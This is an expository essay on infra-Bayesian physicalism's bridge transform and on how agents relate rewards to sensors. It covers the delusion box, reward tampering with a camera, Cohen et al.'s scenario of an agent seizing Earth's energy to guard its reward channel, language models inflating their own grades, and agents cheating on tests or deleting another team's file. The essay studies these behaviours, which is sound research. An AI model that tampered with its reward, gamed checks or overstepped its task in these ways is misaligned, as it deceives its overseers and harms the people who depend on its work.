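Even a good test can find more than one program in the same process. Suppose an electronic gate gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because it gives a 1 only for two 1s. If high means 0, it computes OR, because it gives a 0 only for two 0s. Both mappings are short and fast and cover every possible input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* uses such a system to show that what something computes can depend on how the next device uses its output.

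A bridge rule that includes the robot's program can often resolve this ambiguity. Swapping 0 and 1 when reading the voltages turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, which usually gives a different program. The robot's program therefore determines part of the encoding, and the rule doesn't need extra bits to specify that part. This fails for programs that only move data around. The ring of eight cells works the same way if every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0, which is why the reasoner needed percepts to choose between "cell 3" and "cell 3 inverted".

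In 2012 the philosopher Shagrir argued that the available theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepted a similar conclusion for a computer that runs two AI programs at once. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, André Curtis-Trudel doubts that scientists need a single criterion to separate real computations from spurious ones, and would ask which descriptions serve their purposes. This approach suits an engineer who wants to predict the robot's next reading and can discard any mapping that predicts badly. It gives less guidance to a reasoner deciding which of two machines with the same past readings it is.

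These tests also don't settle the question about the computer two atoms thick. A mapping can take its states from the upper layer, the lower layer, or both together. All three mappings follow the program's steps, but a designer still has to decide whether they describe one run, two or three.

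## The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, includes a test for whether a physical world runs a program on a given input. The test doesn't count runs, so the second layer of atoms in the two-layer computer adds nothing by going through the same steps as the first. A reasoner can use the test to search a hypothetical world for its own program and the inputs it should expect, so nobody has to write a separate bridge rule or learn one from data.

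Kosoy and Appel avoid bridge rules partly because they argue that a Cartesian agent such as AIXI would be very unsure what happens next if someone threw a towel over its camera and every pixel turned black. For such an agent, "when all my pixels are black, the laws of physics change" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics never change", because the condition is short when written in terms of percepts. Written in terms of particles, it would be very long, since it would have to single out one camera from everything else in the universe. A Cartesian agent also can't favor a theory for explaining its existence, as evolution explains human existence, because its hypotheses begin with its first percept.

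### Belief as a set of probabilities

The theory replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the idea to Isaac Levi, who called such a set a credal set, and Peter Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around it. The agent doesn't consider any distribution in the set more likely than another. It judges each action by its worst expected result across the set.

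Suppose the robot knows only that the chance of the lemon being ripe is between 0.3 and 0.8. It loses 10 points if it picks an unripe lemon, none if it picks a ripe one, and 5 if it leaves the lemon alone. The expected loss from picking is 7 if the chance is 0.3 and 2 if it is 0.8. The worst case is 7, so the robot leaves the lemon alone. If it had averaged the two chances to 0.55, the expected loss from picking would have been 4.5, and it would have picked the lemon.

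In an interview (Filan, 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*), Kosoy explained why averaging isn't good enough. Suppose an agent receives one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, but it has no correct hypothesis about the odd days. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses and only a third of them are 1s, this mistake can also stop it from learning the rule for the even days. An agent that uses a set of distributions can leave the odd bits unspecified and still learn the rule for the even ones. A reasoner smaller than the world it models always lacks a correct hypothesis about some part of that world.

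Kosoy and Appel also allow the probabilities in a distribution to add up to less than 1, and call the result a contribution. Whenever a set contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one, and every mixture of its members. If one member gives 0.6 to "yellow" and 0.4 to "grey", for example, the set also contains 0.6 for "yellow" and nothing for "grey". An agent that wants to consider only the cases without "grey" can keep that contribution. It doesn't scale the 0.6 back up to 1, so a hypothesis that made these cases unlikely has less influence on the decision. If Θ is the set and L(x) is the loss in case x, then

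Θ(L) = the largest value, over all contributions θ in Θ, of the sum of θ(x) × L(x)

### Two kinds of ignorance in one hypothesis

A physicalist hypothesis covers both what the physical world is like and what programs output, neither of which the agent knows. Γ is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs. For three programs that each return one bit, Γ has 2³ = 8 members. At most one of them is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs can't tell which. Each member assigns an output even to programs that never stop, which does no harm because nothing in the physical world can contradict those outputs.

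Φ is the set of possible physical worlds, each of which may be a complete history. Different hypotheses may use different sets, so one can describe the room as furniture and another as quantum fields. The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of contributions over pairs of a member of Γ and a member of Φ, so it can link the two. For example, if the robot types a sum into a working calculator, it may not know the answer or what the screen will show, but it knows that they will match.

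The bridge transform uses such links to work out which programs the world runs. It adds a third item, α, the subset of Γ containing the assignments of outputs that fit everything the physical world has computed. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α gives 63, the world has computed the product. If one gives 16 and another 42, nothing in the world can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed the multiplication into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

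Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) in which y, the actual assignment of outputs, belongs to α. Their definition of the bridge transform, Br(Θ), is that a contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ

and, for any s: Γ → Γ,

pr_(Γ×Φ) χ_(elΓ×Φ) (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

The first condition means that θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α. If α is supposed to contain everything that fits the physical facts, it has to contain the truth.

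The second condition tests whether α is too large. Its symbols apply from right to left. The rule s maps each assignment of outputs to an assignment, possibly the same one. It acts on y in every triple, while id, the rule that changes nothing, leaves α and the physical world x alone. Then χ deletes any triple whose new y falls outside α, along with its weight, and pr drops α from the remaining triples. For every such s, the result must be a contribution in Θ. This means that if α is correct, the true outputs could be swapped for any others in α, and the agent's hypothesis would still allow the same physical world.

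Kosoy and Appel didn't arrive at the definition through this intuition. They justify it mainly by the theorems that follow from it.

### One program with a one-bit answer

Suppose there is only one program, which tests whether a certain large number is prime and returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Γ is then {0, 1}. In one hypothesis, a memory cell in the robot stores the answer, so the cell is low if the answer is 0 and high if it is 1. In another, the physical world is the same whichever answer is right. The table shows the test applied to four candidates in which the answer is 0, using a substitution that turns 0 into 1.

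| Physical world | Candidate | After the substitution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell stores the answer | answer 0, α = {0, 1}, cell low | answer 1, cell low | rejected, because Θ rules this out |
| Cell stores the answer | answer 0, α = {0}, cell low | deleted, because 1 is not in α | accepted |
| Same whatever the answer | answer 0, α = {0, 1} | answer 1, same world | accepted |
| Same whatever the answer | answer 0, α = {0} | deleted, because 1 is not in α | accepted |

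If the cell stores the answer, α has to shrink to {0}, so the world has run the program. If the physical world is the same whatever the answer, α may stay at {0, 1}, but the last row passes too, so we can't tell whether the program ran. The rock that Putnam could label with any program's states is an example of the second case, because its temperature would be the same whatever the program returned.

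Most real cases lie in between. If the cell stores the wrong bit 10% of the time, it is high with a probability of 0.1 when the answer is 0 and 0.9 when the answer is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that

greatest probability that the program did not run = 1 − d

where d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities of each physical state. Here d is half of 0.8 + 0.8, or 0.8, so the probability that the program didn't run is at most 0.2. With three such cells that make errors independently, the limit falls to 0.056. Extra copies make it more certain that the program ran, but they don't make it run more.

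A coin toss can hide the answer completely. Suppose the cell stores the answer after heads and the opposite after tails. If the physical description includes only the cell, the cell is high half the time whatever the answer is, so α may stay at {0, 1}. If the description also includes the coin, the two together reveal the answer, and α has to shrink. The coin is a one-bit encryption key. Since a physical world can be a whole history, it still includes a key that someone later destroyed. The definition also doesn't limit how hard the decoding can be. It would therefore count jessicata's encrypted program as running, whether or not the key survives.

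This does not work with ordinary probability. If Θ contains a single distribution in which the answer is certainly 0, substituting 1 always gives something Θ rules out, even when the physical world is the same either way. According to a reply under Kosoy and Appel's post, someone who asks whether the universe is running 2 + 2 will always get a yes. Before the agent can ask whether anything physical depends on an output, it has to be uncertain about that output without assigning it a probability.

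This seems to make whether a program runs depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is part of the physical world, so once it knows an answer, that answer is stored in the world. They suggest that different agents could therefore agree about which programs run, but they haven't proved it. Their reply is little help with hypothetical worlds where nobody knows the answer.

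### Finding the robot from its source code

An agent's source code is a program too, which takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Suppose the robot's camera can read only "yellow" or "grey", and the robot responds by moving its arm left or right. Γ then has four members, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the response to yellow and the second is the response to grey.

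Take a hypothesis in which a yellow lemon is in view and the program's response to "yellow" determines how the arm moves. If the arm moves left, α is {LL, LR}. Both members give the same response to "yellow", so this world runs the robot's program on "yellow". They differ on "grey", so nothing shows that it runs the program on "grey". The hypothesis therefore predicts that the robot will see yellow. The security camera by the door still holds the code for grey, but this doesn't affect the prediction, because the arm would move the same way whatever the robot's response to "grey".

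Kosoy and Appel conclude that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules and so avoid the extra bits those rules add. A law of physics with an exception for black pixels would again be very long. They estimate that the exception would add about the length of the agent's own source code.

The hypothesis still has to supply the information that a bridge rule would, such as that the arm depends on the program's response to "yellow" and not its response to "grey". Filan asked how much work it takes to specify such links. Kosoy answered that the agent should start with a prior that allows any link, or none, and narrow it down with evidence. Whether this saves bits depends on how short the hypotheses with the right links are. Kosoy and Appel leave the prior undefined and list finding a natural candidate as future work, so nobody can yet compare the length of such a hypothesis with that of a world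 program and bridge program.

Solomonoff's prior includes every computable prior, but Kosoy and Appel argue that this doesn't guarantee it includes the physicalist's predictions, because a program for those predictions has to contain the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so no finite program could make these predictions for AIXI. More generally, they cite a result that an agent's intelligence, measured against Solomonoff's prior, can't exceed the complexity of its code. A very intelligent Cartesian agent would therefore give physicalism little weight at first and need a lot of data to discover it. By the same argument, an intelligent physicalist agent would give little weight to the idea that it stands outside the physical world.

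Kosoy mentioned that an agent with access to an outside computer might be an exception, because it could find a short version of its own code that runs there and use that code to state the physicalist hypothesis.

### Choosing a policy

Like the updateless agents described earlier, a physicalist agent chooses a complete policy, π, in advance. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, which differ from one hypothesis to another, and averages the results using the hypotheses' prior probabilities. It then calculates

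loss of π = the largest expected value of L(y, α) over the contributions that give weight only to pairs consistent with π

and picks the policy with the smallest loss.

In practice, this can work much like updating. Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 90% to a hypothesis under which its program runs only on "yellow", and 10% to one under which it runs only on "grey". The robot's planned response to "grey" makes a difference only under the second hypothesis, so the robot will choose the response that is best under that hypothesis, however low its prior. A hypothesis under which the program runs on every possible reading also tends to have little influence, because everything happens whatever the robot decides.

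Under the simplest version of this rule, the robot must also plan for cases where someone runs its program on a false history, in which it remembers a lemon that was never there. It then can't rely on its memories, and so it can't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore attribute an action to a policy only if the program also ran on every earlier stage of the same history and really chose the actions it remembers. Sleep and anaesthesia don't violate this condition as long as the history continues where it left off. A similar condition requires the agent's outside computer to have given correct answers so far.

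The number of identical copies makes no difference. The robot treats a world that runs its program on "yellow" in one machine the same as a world that does so in ten. In UDASSA, by contrast, extra copies can add weight. Kosoy defended her answer with a version of the thick computer. Two servers in separate rooms may look like two copies, but it is much less clear how many copies there are when a single server computes every byte twice to catch errors. Two runs of the program with different inputs do count separately, since they are different computations.

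The loss L depends only on which computations the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent can prefer that the world run its own code on pleasant inputs. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines diamonds, and then prefers that the world run computations of that theory that contain many diamonds. Such an agent values a simulated diamond as much as any other. Kosoy accepts this and has said that people may find it either objectionable or liberating.

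### Why the agent can never want less to happen

The last row of the table, where α = {0} passes even though nothing physical depends on the answer, has an awkward consequence. The agent can be certain that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Suppose a designer assigns a loss of 5 if a program that simulates someone in pain runs, and 0 otherwise. The agent judges every policy by its worst case, and in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. It therefore has no reason to prevent it. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with any loss function L will act as if it had the function

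L^max(y, α) = the largest value of L(y, α′) over all α′ that contain y and lie within α

A smaller α means the world has run more computations. L^max gives the painful program a loss of 5 whether or not there is evidence that it runs. More generally, L^max never goes up when the world runs more computations. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

A reply under their post gives an example. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green one. Having neither experience must be at least as bad as having one, which must be at least as bad as having both. The agent may like red much more than green, but it can't dislike either. Two agents also can't have exactly opposite interests, since the loss functions L and −L can both meet the requirement only if L is constant.

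Kosoy and Appel accepted this so that adding detail to a description could only narrow down what the agent already considered possible. A description of the room in terms of furniture may include a clock whose hands move the same way whatever the answer to the prime test is. A more detailed description may include a chip in the clock that stores the answer. If the agent had concluded from the first description that the program wasn't running, the second would contradict that conclusion. There may always be more detail to find, so the agent can never rule out that a program is running.

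The principle makes a selfish agent strongly fear death. In Kosoy and Appel's version of a selfish loss function, if a copy of the agent has a history that stops early, that history counts as if it had continued in the worst possible way. The agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, so if one copy's life has a loss of 2 and another's has 9, the agent's loss is 2. Cai, the AI with the anvil, would have good reason to move out of the way unless another copy elsewhere was doing well. But no life could be so bad that Cai would prefer the anvil. For agents that care about more than themselves, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, rather than death.

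Kosoy and Appel called this odd and admitted that people seem to have preferences that break the rule. They thought the most likely explanation was that people aren't perfect physicalists. Other possibilities were that the theory is wrong, that apparent preferences for death reflect a belief in an afterlife, or that people should accept the rule. They also considered an AI that follows a user's preferences after converting them to fit the rule, and argued that in all probable cases the result would be close to what the user wanted. One exception is a choice between the destruction of everything and something even worse.

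Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, strongly opposes this kind of reassurance. He imagines an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. He assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person in the same way grows more slowly than the number of copies. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, and one more makes almost no difference. For example, if the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, going from none to one adds 1, but going from a million to a million and one adds 0.0005. The agent doesn't suppose that the quarks are full of ice cream, because that would be good, so it chooses to torture the person to get the child an ice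 cream.

Matolcsi concludes that worst-case reasoning is at fault, not just physicalism. Kosoy replied that the conclusion also requires assuming that anything at all might be running somewhere. Her theory assumes this because of how it handles more detailed descriptions, and she conjectures that handling them this way is important for learning. Her reply shows that other agents who reason from the worst case can avoid the principle, but the torture example still applies to the 2021 theory.

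### A bridge transform that can say no

Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle, and Ogren worked it out in detail in 2025. The new conservative bridge transform takes the old transform and keeps only the contributions in which α is as large as possible. It then adds the substitutions and mixtures needed to make the result a proper set of contributions. When the physical world doesn't depend on the answer to the prime test, the new transform keeps α = {0, 1} and drops α = {0}. The agent can then be certain that the program isn't running, and a preference against running it can affect the agent's actions. Selfish agents with several copies also no longer have to judge their situation by the best-off copy.

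Ogren also defines what counts as an acceptable belief about running programs, without referring to physics. Such a belief must pass the same substitution test as before. An agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 in a world that hasn't computed it. If one program runs only when a second program returns 0, and the second can return only 0 or 1, the world must run the second program too, since something has to determine whether the first one runs. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces acceptable beliefs and can produce every one of them.

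The conservative transform lacks the property that Kosoy and Appel had tried to protect. In 2021 they considered a similar repair, keeping only the largest sets, and expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn. Ogren gives a small example. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program definitely isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain of the output, while its description of the physical world stays the same, the transform implies that the program definitely is running. Narrowing the agent's beliefs has turned one certainty into its opposite. The original transform avoids this because it allows for both possibilities from the start.

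The new version also means that some earlier work needs to be redone. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the original transform to quantum theory, but calls the framework somewhat tentative. As Kosoy described the idea to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value, and the Born rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately. The hypothesis places no constraints on the correlations between them. Because of the monotonicity principle, the worst case is that the world runs as few computations as possible, and Kosoy believes that this reproduces the usual predictions without many branches. Several of the proofs rely on the principle, and Ogren suggests studying quantum mechanics again without it.

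### Theorems and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel proved their results for finite sets of programs and physical states. The transform exists for every hypothesis, and dropping α from the result gives back the original hypothesis. Programs whose outputs follow from those of other programs can be left out without changing anything. Small changes in a hypothesis lead to small changes in the result, although this can fail when there are infinitely many physical states. For example, in a series of hypotheses where two answers from a program produce more and more similar physical worlds, the program may count as running throughout the series but not at its limit.

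In the Cartesian case, the physicalist calculation gives every policy the same loss as the ordinary one. This remains true if the agent has an outside computer, provided the programs on it have no connection with the agent's choices. The two calculations disagree in some worlds where a predictor simulates the agent, because a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experiences as its own.

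The claimed advantages in learning are still conjectures. Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the difference between its loss and the loss it would have had if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel et al., 2025) proves limits on regret for agents that use sets of probabilities. *New Paper*, its announcement on LessWrong, describes these limits as slightly looser than those for ordinary probability. But these agents receive their observations through a fixed channel, and nobody has proved such limits for physicalist agents. Ogren considers this the biggest gap in the theory now that the monotonicity principle is optional. Nor has anyone shown that either version of the bridge transform is the only transform with the properties a designer would want.

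The protection against simulators in other universes is also unproved. Kosoy and Appel argue that without the penalty for a bridge rule, a simulated version of the robot's world would no longer look overwhelmingly more likely than the real one, though they don't claim the simulators' hypothesis would disappear. Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree. A robot then couldn't conclude that it was in a simulation while the people around it, with the same evidence, concluded that they weren't.

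Kosoy outlined one simple guarantee to Filan. If an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that adds almost nothing to its loss, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The guarantee would not cover a robot that could learn about anvils only by standing under a falling one.

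## How the assumed mapping decides whether an agent protects its sensors or the world

Suppose the robot's owner wants a fresh yellow lemon on the table. The owner gives the robot a reward of 1 for every hour that its camera register holds the code for yellow, and 0 otherwise. The robot can earn the reward by replacing the lemon before it turns brown, or by taping a yellow sheet over the lens. Which of these a capable robot chooses depends on what it assumes the reward is for.

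Under a proximal mapping, the reward depends on the state of the sensor or signal channel, here the register's 24 memory cells. Under a distal mapping, it depends on the outside state that the sensor normally reports, here the colour of the lemon. A robot that values the proximal state guards the register and its cable, and no longer needs the lemon once the yellow sheet is up. A robot that values the distal state guards the lemon, and also wipes the lens and repairs the cable because it needs to see the lemon to look after it. Both robots will normally buy lemons and clean the lens, so the owner may notice no difference until one of them finds a way to make the register record yellow without a lemon, such as yellow tape.

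The lemon and the register are two links in a longer chain. Light travels from the lemon to the lens, the register stores a colour code, and a program turns the code into a reward number and writes it elsewhere in memory. A robot could value the state of any link. One that valued only the reward number would guard the memory that holds it and might let the camera break.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own input. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d. If the environment sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o). They called this device the delusion box. In the robot's case, d could turn every colour into yellow.

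They compared four types of agent. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the definitions and results, which the table puts in words.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the rewards it receives | Yes, because the box can set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, because the box can supply those observations |
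| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world |
| Knowledge-seeking | observations it had thought improbable | Not consistently, because rewriting an observation can't add information about the world |

The argument for the first agent compares two averages. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), because honest work might pay the full 1 if there is no box. The box is therefore certain to be the better choice once

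P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. The agent can cross this threshold by exploring, since a robot that has held a yellow sheet in front of its lens once and checked the register will be nearly certain that the trick works. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and alter the agent's code. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so damage to the code is the main thing that could still reduce that reward. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, but a robot that seeks only surprises is of little use to an owner who wants a fresh lemon.

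Hibbard describes the box as a formal version of wireheading. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness in his mental model. Watching a film doesn't interfere with this, because a viewer who knows it is fiction doesn't use it to update beliefs about the dogs.

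One of his examples has an environment variable, s, which is either true or false and which the agent's sensor normally reports. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of s, and it can override its own observation with any value it likes. An agent that leaves its sensor alone is certain of three steps in every four and guesses the fourth correctly half the time:

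(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent keeps overriding the sensor, it loses track of s and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. An agent that scored 1 for correctly guessing its next observation, rather than s, could override the sensor and score 1 every time.

The agent also has to learn that s and its observation are different things. Hibbard's agent learns this by overriding the sensor for a step or two and then stopping. The observation returns to the value it had before, so something other than the sensor must have stored that value. The robot could run the same experiment by putting up the yellow sheet and then taking it down. It would find the lemon as brown as before.

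Such an agent keeps watching because better estimates raise its expected utility. In a deterministic world, that incentive disappears once the agent has an accurate model. In Hibbard's other example, a 1% chance of an unexpected change at each step is enough to keep it watching. Hibbard also proves that the agent will not rewrite its utility function to allow delusion later, because it judges any rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, which is false for a robot whose program is stored in ordinary memory chips.

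A harder problem is that the designer must describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned a model. Hibbard proposes specifications, such as text or images, that an algorithm matches to structures in the learned model. In his example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and the model's format already separates environment variables from observations. But a physical robot's model contains the lemon and the register side by side, so a specification made of lemon pictures might match the lemon, a photograph of a lemon, or the image data in the register. Hibbard acknowledges that specifications can fail to match anything, and that he has two examples rather than a general proof.

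Another objection is that the method needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures first. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. But a robot can have an accurate model of both the lemon and the register and still not know which one its owner cares about.

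### The number on the box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. In the main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how satisfactory the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. So far, the displayed number and the number the camera reads have always been the same. The data therefore fit both a distal mapping, in which the reward is the number the box displays, and a proximal mapping, in which the reward is the number the camera reads. To test which is correct, the agent could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

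Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per round, while tampering pays 1 if the proximal mapping is true and 0 if the distal one is. If the agent considers the mappings equally likely, then

tampering without a test: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

a free test, then the better choice: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

If the agent had to commit without testing, it would work honestly and expect 0.6. With a free test, it expects 0.8, and it will tamper from then on if the test shows that the proximal mapping is true.

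The test is often worth running even if it isn't free and the proximal mapping seems unlikely. Let p be the probability of the proximal mapping and N the number of rounds, and suppose the agent tests by tampering for one round. If the proximal mapping is true, the agent gains 0.4 in every round. Otherwise it loses one round's pay of 0.6. The expected gain over always working honestly is

0.4pN − 0.6(1 − p)

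When p is 1%, this is positive from the 149th round onwards.

If the agent's memory records whatever the camera sees, the paper will produce a recorded reward of 1. This refutes the distal mapping as a prediction about recorded rewards, but the agent could also treat the paper as a false message and conclude that its real reward was still the number on the box. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". No observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, so goals are underdetermined in the same way as physics and bridge rule. An agent that wants to know what people meant learns nothing from the paper. At even odds it should work honestly, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The value of 0.8 is available only to an agent that accepts the recorded reward as the answer.

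The paper's conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the proximal mapping.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal mapping.
- Experiments that separate the two mappings cost little, whichever of them is true.
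- An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control of its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

The assumption about bias seems the easiest for a designer to attack. If p were one in a billion, the gains from the one-round test would outweigh its losses only after about 1.5 billion rounds. But a prior based on program length would make p that small only if the proximal rule were about 30 bits longer than the distal one. There is little reason to expect this, since the proximal rule refers to a state closer to the agent's own memory.

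The last two assumptions concern the danger to people rather than the choice of mapping. In an article for general readers on the website The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that keeps trying to raise the probability that its camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce those risks. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, to build what the article calls a fortress around its camera.

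Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this outcome and have concerns about them. A myopic agent, which considers only the current round, would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and work honestly, but it would tamper if p rose above 0.6. A risk-averse agent would avoid tampering because tampering might yield 0. Imitation learning trains a system to copy people's actions, so it needs no reward. Quantilization makes an agent choose at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions a person might take. If people tamper once in a million actions, that agent tampers at most ten times in a million. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour, but sensors must record that behaviour, so an agent could still confuse the record with the behaviour.

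### A reporter that describes the picture

An owner who doesn't trust the camera might ask the robot whether the lemon is really there. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine why it is difficult to get a reliable answer. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is happening. The model may well represent the tampering internally, because it needs this information to predict the images correctly.

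The owner could train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about the world. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 questions whose answers people have checked. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into words will get them all right, but so will one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. If someone then puts a good photograph of a lemon in front of the lens, the first reporter answers that there is no lemon, while the second answers that there is. The owner can't train this mistake away if the photograph also fools the people who write the answers.

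A preference for short programs may not select the right reporter. If translating the predictor's concepts into human ones takes 5,000 bits and simulating a person's judgement takes 3,000, that preference selects the reporter that simulates the person. The reporter is a kind of bridge rule from the states of a learned model to human words, and the training data don't determine it.

Experiments with simpler cases have been encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The researchers then looked for the correct answers in the models' internal activity using linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of that activity. Probes of the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer, whatever the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the difference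 between truthful and untruthful contexts. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas an owner facing a well-made photograph would not know the right answer.

### What a reward does during training

The argument about the box concerns an agent that plans to obtain reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards need not produce such an agent. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can have only one. A system trained to get pizza would qualify only if it preferred the reward to the pizza. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly without teaching it a model of its environment to plan with.

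In the simplest such method, an action followed by a reward R changes an adjustable number θ in the network by

change in θ = η × R × (slope of log P(action) with respect to θ)

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the robot replaces a browning lemon with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, which makes the probability 50%. The slope is then 0.5. If η is 0.4 and the robot receives a reward of 1 for replacing the lemon, θ rises to 0.2 and the probability to about 55%.

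The reward scales each change to the network, but the network doesn't need to represent the reward. A robot that replaces lemons during training becomes more likely to replace lemons. If it never tries the yellow sheet, no reward directly strengthens that action. Turner's point undermines the inference that training with rewards will produce an agent that plans for reward, but it doesn't affect the analysis of an agent that does.

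The same rule can also produce a reward optimizer. A network that models its grader and predicts what the grader will approve can score well on many tasks, so training may strengthen the parts that do this. The rule doesn't determine whether a given network ends up pursuing lemons, scores, or neither.

It is hard to tell whether an agent that corrupts its reward signal values that signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models graded their own work. When a model's grade determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. The inflation was worst on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. When the researchers cut the link between grade and reward, reward and accuracy stayed related. The models learned to corrupt their reward signal, but they need not have valued it. Each high grade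 earned a high reward, which made high grades more likely, just as the robot became more likely to replace lemons.

### What cheating rates leave open

Agents built on current models often take shortcuts, and developers differ widely in how far they have reduced this. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

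Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer as cheating, along with crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that several teams use. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed. The agent may have been pursuing a real state of the outside world, an emptier disk, with no regard for the other team. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also defines cheating by conduct, as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule.

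Agents may also cheat because they have seen others do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated. But most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which is hard to explain if they were only doing what they expected to earn approval. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

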